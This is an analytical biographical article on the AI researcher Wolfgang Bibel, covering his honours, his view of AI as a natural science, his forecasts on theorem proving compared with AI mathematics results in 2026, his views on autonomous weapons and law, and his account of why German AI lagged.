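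The professor in the Netherlands was Holger Hoos, who took his doctorate with Bibel in 1998. Twenty years later Hoos helped to start CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, which may be the origin of a story that Bibel set off the events behind it. CLAIRE's *About* page names Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek as the initiators. It lists three prompts: a letter of intent by 25 European countries on 10 April 2018, a European Commission paper two weeks later and an earlier call for a European machine-learning laboratory. It does not mention Bibel. Unless better evidence turns up, his connection with CLAIRE is that he taught one of its founders.

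### Honours

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), then called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, introduced its fellowship in 1990. AAAI members nominated candidates, and the Fellows were chosen in a special election. *AAAI News* in AI Magazine listed the first 74 Fellows, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Geoffrey Hinton and Bibel. Bibel was the only one with a post at a German institution, and TU Darmstadt calls him the first German Fellow. Wahlster followed in 1993, according to AAAI's list, although he gave the year as 1994 in his speech.

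In 2019 the GI named Bibel one of ten "influential minds" in German AI history, as part of a project with funding from the federal research ministry. Siekmann, Wahlster and Brewka were also chosen. Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Recent news* reports that the jury had 18 experts. They chose from more than 80 nominees, according to the Fraunhofer ICT Group, which lists the winners. The rules excluded the dead, so Veenker, who died in 1996, could not be considered. The list therefore covers only living researchers and is a weaker guide to German AI history than its title suggests.

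The awarding bodies confirm the year of most of his other honours. IJCAI gives 1999 for the Walker award, and Gesellschaft für Informatik (2016) gives 2006 for his GI fellowship. The year of the Herbrand Award comes from Wahlster. The date of the Silver Core, awarded by the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), is less certain. IFIP WG 8.2's *IFIP Service Awards* explains what the award is for.

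| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Fellow | AAAI | Unusual distinction in AI |
| 1998 (probably) | Silver Core | IFIP | Service on its committees, working groups or congresses |
| 1999 | Fellow | ECCAI, now EurAI | Sustained contributions to AI in Europe |
| 1999 | Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award | IJCAI | Contributions and service to AI over a career |
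| 2006 | Fellow | GI | Work in AI and the foundations of computer science |
| 2006 | Herbrand Award | CADE, the conference on automated deduction | Life's work in automated deduction |
| 2018 | Distinguished Service Award | EurAI | Part in founding AI research and its organisations in Germany and Europe |
| 2019 | One of ten "influential minds" | GI | Influence on German AI history |

Several of these honours came from organisations that Bibel had founded or led. EurAI gave him two, and he had been president of the IJCAI trustees ten years before he received the Walker award. This is normal for service awards, and IJCAI had given the Walker award only five times before. But these honours provide little evidence about the quality of his research.

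The Herbrand Award is much better evidence of that. Its earlier winners include Peter Andrews and Alan Robinson, the inventor of resolution. Bibel was part of the CADE community and had co-edited its 1980 proceedings, but many of the researchers there had spent their careers on the rival method, resolution.

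## What does Bibel think about AI as a science, its dangers and its future in Germany?

Bibel called his Darmstadt chair "Intellectics" because he regards AI as a natural science first and a technology second. He explains this view in *On a Scientific Discipline (Once) Named AI* (Bibel, 2018), a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

### A third natural science

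Physics studies matter and biology studies life. Bibel thinks this leaves out a third kind of natural phenomenon, which includes sensing, communication, emotion, thinking and consciousness. His examples include a bee that collects nectar and finds its way back to the hive, and a mathematician who finds a proof. For thousands of years, people could only speculate about how either does this. Bibel said in 2020 that you can often read anger in someone's face, but that this doesn't tell you what anger is.

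He argues that the computer changed this, because researchers could now write a theory of a mental ability as a program and test it by running the program. He credits the founders of AI, who met at the Dartmouth conference in 1956, with this change. John McCarthy, the driving force behind the meeting, for some time considered naming the field "cognology", but the growing community adopted the phrase "artificial intelligence" from the conference title.

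This account is a little unfair to psychology, since Wilhelm Wundt opened a laboratory for psychological experiments in Leipzig in 1879. Still, Wundt could only measure what people did and reported. A programmer can build a mechanism and see whether it produces the same behaviour, which is new.

Bibel distinguishes two levels at which one can study a mind. The lower level is the physical process, such as the firing of nerve cells, and the higher level is the function of that process, such as searching for a proof. He compares this to a computer, where someone who recorded every bit that moved but knew nothing about the program would not understand what the machine was doing. They would have to recover the program from the recording, which Bibel calls "functionality extraction".

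His main example of what goes wrong without the higher level is the Human Brain Project, a European effort costing about a billion euros that aimed to replicate the brain on a computer. Bibel complained that its twelve subprojects did not mention AI and that no leading AI researchers took part. He suggested extending the project by extracting functions from its simulations. He thought a mathematician's brain was far out of reach but a bee's was already realistic.

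One of the paper's reviewers answered that extracting programs from brain simulations would be seen as a breakthrough and become central to such projects. Bibel printed the comment in a footnote, apparently as encouragement, but it weakens his complaint. If the reviewer was right, the main obstacle was the lack of a working method, and Bibel did not offer one. Even with artificial neural networks, where researchers can record every number, they still struggle to work out what the network is computing.

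Bibel proposes starting at the higher level to study consciousness. Logicians have formal systems for reasoning about what someone knows, and he would apply one to a self that knows that it knows. Researchers could then look for the matching processes in the brain. He presents this as one idea among several. The model might explain self-knowledge, but it is unclear why a system that fits it should feel anything.

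Bibel also complains that more than half a dozen disciplines now share the subject. He says that AI narrowed to applications during its first boom in the 1980s, and that researchers who cared about basic questions left in frustration to found cognitive science. Biology, psychology, philosophy and other fields set up their own computational branches. He argues that researchers therefore duplicate each other's work and miss methods that neighbouring fields already have.

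The dates do not quite fit, because the Cognitive Science Society was founded in 1979, before the boom. Bibel's comparison with physics is also weak. He says it would be ridiculous for chemists, biologists and geologists each to study protons and electrons separately. But chemists do study electrons, and he considers the division between physics and chemistry well justified. Researchers in several disciplines can study the same subject if they ask different questions about it. The duplication he describes may be real, but he doesn't measure how much harm it does.

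Bibel accepts that the split is permanent, because competition between the disciplines would prevent a merger. He would settle for a common umbrella, with a joint international conference and suitable university courses. In 2020 he admitted that the name "Intellectics" had apparently not been well enough received. It had some use in Munich, where an "Intellektik" committee served as a discussion forum in early West German cognitive science. The historian Helen Piel has a chapter on the committee in the Deutsches Museum volume introduced by Seising. In 2022 Bibel told TU Darmstadt he regretted that people still saw AI mainly as technology.

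### Logic and "gut feelings"

The two levels also led Bibel to a prediction. By 2018 the program AlphaZero had learned chess and similar games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It used deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Some people speculated that learning from scratch would also succeed in many other fields.

Bibel agreed that it might work well beyond games, but he thought this "very unlikely" where structured knowledge is involved. His example was theorem proving. Mathematicians study for years before they can prove anything new, so he concluded that the knowledge they gain is essential, and that programs would need to handle it at the higher level, by explicit reasoning.

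He therefore proposed combining the two approaches. Logic-based provers would produce the structured steps of a proof, while deep learning would take the place of the mathematician's "gut feelings", for example in choosing which of many lemmas to try. He complained that specialists in neural networks and specialists in logic rarely worked together.

Bibel cited earlier work on the combination. It has worked on a small scale in connection provers that learn and in the study he co-wrote on lemmas.

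By the autumn of 2026, however, general AI models were solving major open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model tried about 4,000 problems and the release covered 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and special cases of another 27%.

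Three weeks later, on 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction. A version followed the next day in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

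Bibel expected that producing proof steps would need the techniques of automated theorem proving "also in the future". He was wrong about this, as general models now write the steps themselves, and formal logic is often used afterwards to check them. This checking is incomplete, and most of the results first appeared without a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues found one for 42% of the October problems, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts the share at about a third.

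He was right that logic would still be needed. A model can write a convincing argument that has a gap in it. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others. A Lean proof removes this risk if someone has stated the theorem correctly in Lean. Logic may also have helped train the model, because developers can use a proof checker to reward correct proofs during training. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the model's training, so it is hard to tell how much logic contributed.

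None of this tests Bibel's doubt about learning from scratch. AlphaZero learned without human games, but general models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics textbooks and papers, so they start with much of the knowledge Bibel considered essential. A proper test would give a system the axioms and rules of inference, but no human proofs, and see whether it could prove deep theorems.

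The success of models trained on human mathematics fits Bibel's view that accumulated knowledge matters. But he also assumed that programs would have to use that knowledge through explicit logical reasoning. This now looks mistaken, because a neural network can evidently learn enough from text to do original mathematics.

Bibel also wanted the higher level for the sake of understanding, and the new proofs support his argument. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. For the earlier release, it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving mathematicians much idea of why it is true or how the model found the proof.

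### Weapons, ethics and law

The 2018 paper also contains Bibel's clearest statements on the dangers of AI. He wrote that a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, "should definitely be agreed upon and enforced". He supported the campaign by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others to warn the public about such harmful uses. But he did not explain how to enforce a ban. That is the difficult part, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which inspectors cannot count as they count missiles.

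Bibel also wanted AI researchers to work out ethical rules and build them into autonomous systems. This is easiest with the kind of AI he worked on, in which programs reason with rules that people write down. A neural network learns its behaviour in training, so its developers cannot simply insert a rule and rely on the network to follow it. Somebody also has to choose the rules, and AI researchers have no special authority to do so.

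Governments were already setting up committees to write norms for autonomous systems. Bibel complained that the members were usually politicians, theologians and philosophers, with few AI experts who could foresee what the technology would make possible. This was less true at the European level. In June 2018, a month before he presented the paper, the European Commission appointed an expert group on AI whose members included Barry O'Sullivan of EurAI.

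There are good reasons to include experts, since a committee that misunderstands the technology will write poor rules. But experts cannot always foresee what comes next. Few people knew more about theorem proving than Bibel, and eight years later his own forecast about it had turned out to be partly wrong.

Bibel had been thinking about the dangers of AI since at least his time in Vancouver. In *The Technological Change of Reality* (Bibel, 1988), which the journal *AI and Society* published in 1989, he began with the general unease about technological progress and weighed the dangers of AI against its benefits.

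He has been more optimistic about AI in law. In *AI and the Conquest of Complexity in Law* (Bibel, 2004), he described problems with legal systems that AI might overcome and discussed the social and philosophical resistance he saw among lawyers. In 2018 he still complained that law "badly lacks the precision" that AI could offer.

Lawyers can reasonably reply that legislators often use vague terms such as "reasonable care" on purpose, because they cannot foresee every case and want to give judges some discretion. Greater precision would help with tax tables or benefit rules, but many disputes are about the facts or about what is fair, and a more exact law would not settle those.

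His largest hope is for society as a whole. He told TU Darmstadt in May 2022 that insights from AI might help save humanity from climate catastrophe, or even from "totally unnecessary wars" like the one in Ukraine. He suggests how in the 2018 paper. Bibel thinks many personal and political disputes arise because each side has limited and uncertain knowledge and jumps to its own solution. An AI system could help the sides understand each other by showing where their assumptions and preferences differ.

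This could work when people misunderstand each other, but it would help much less when they understand each other well and want incompatible things, as the two sides in a war over territory often do. Climate change is similar, because governments have known the basic science for decades and mostly argue about who should bear the costs.

No public statement by Bibel since 2022 has turned up on language models, humans losing control of AI or the EU AI Act. None of the titles dblp lists for him up to 2024 deals with these subjects. The nearest is "Komputer kreiert Wissenschaft" (computer creates science), a 2022 article in *Informatik Spektrum*. In his 2024 note on theorem proving, Bibel mentions in passing that a search strategy might be "learned", but he doesn't discuss language models. He may have discussed these subjects in a talk or interview that is hard to find.

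### Why Germany fell behind

In his 2020 article on German AI, Bibel also tried to explain why the country had started so late. Germany had one early chance around 1945, when the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse designed a logic-based programming language, the Plankalkül, and applied it to theorem proving and chess. Zuse then went back to building and selling computers, and Bibel regards him as lost to AI from then on.

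By the 1960s American companies dominated the German computer market, and the federal government wanted to catch up. In 1967 it set up a 12-member advisory council on data processing, and in 1968 a committee of 16 professors to plan computer science degrees. Five people sat on both bodies. Bibel lists all 23 members, including Friedrich Bauer and Klaus Samelson, his later opponents in Munich.

Bibel finds no sign that any of them had proven expertise in logic or universal computation, except possibly Karl Steinbuch, who had invented an early learning machine called the Lernmatrix. He holds these bodies and their successors responsible for years of computer science policy that ignored AI. AI was not among the 13 subject areas of the 1972 national research programme.

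This view has some merit, since the committees did shape the new subject and AI was missing from it. But the government could hardly have appointed many AI experts in 1967. Bibel believes he is the oldest living scientist in Germany who was doing AI research before 1970. The government could have asked a logician, such as his doctoral supervisor Kurt Schütte, though a logician might not have argued for AI.

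His test of expertise is also narrow. Helmar Frank, another council member, had edited a 1964 book on machine learning, language translation and speech generation, among other topics. Bibel does not count this as AI expertise because Frank and Steinbuch belonged to cybernetics, the study of communication and control systems, which he thinks lacked a proper basis in logic. He writes that "well-founded" AI later displaced cybernetics completely. This was an odd claim to make in 2020, when the most successful AI systems were neural networks that learned from data, and so had more in common with Steinbuch's machine than with a theorem prover.

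Bibel's broader explanation is that Germany is no longer a good place for scientists of the rank of Einstein or Zuse. He wants the country to recognise outstanding people and give them protected freedom, instead of making them write endless grant applications and submit to "democratically watered down evaluation procedures". He presents this as a thesis that still needs investigation.

A system that relies on recognising great minds also depends on who recognises them, and Bibel's own career does little to support it. In the 1970s Bauer had protected freedom, while Bibel depended on a DFG grant, for which he had to apply like anyone else.

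Bibel calls the establishment of AI in Germany a success, though a late one, and notes that the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence has more than 1,000 employees. But he complains that only a few German results are outstanding by international standards and that American and Chinese companies dominate the market. He blames this partly on a habit of following trends set abroad. Even in self-driving cars, he wrote, the Californian company Waymo was far ahead of Germany, which prides itself on its car industry.

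His old department is a small example of this habit. In 2018 he criticised the open letter calling for ELLIS, a European network for machine learning, because he thought it promoted too narrow a view of AI. By 2022 TU Darmstadt had an ELLIS unit and listed it as one of the supports for its AI research. Joining was probably sensible, given how well machine learning has done since then.

As a remedy, Bibel proposes a flagship research project on logical calculi, which are formal systems for reasoning by fixed rules. He thinks Germany could take the lead here because of its tradition in logic, which runs from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz to Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern predicate logic. Leibniz hoped that people would settle disputes by calculation, and Bibel ends his article with Leibniz's word for it, "calculemus" (let us calculate).

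Bibel was hardly a neutral judge, since this was his own field. The DFG had also funded a similar deduction programme in the 1990s, but German connection provers still fell behind.

But formal logic has since become much more important. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a group of its AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine reports that the translation took 11 days and ran to some 13 million lines of code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

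Bibel therefore chose a subject with a future when most governments were funding machine learning. But machine learning made formal proof practical on this scale. A German project limited to logical calculi would probably have missed this development, while one built on his 2018 proposal to combine logic with deep learning would have had a better chance.
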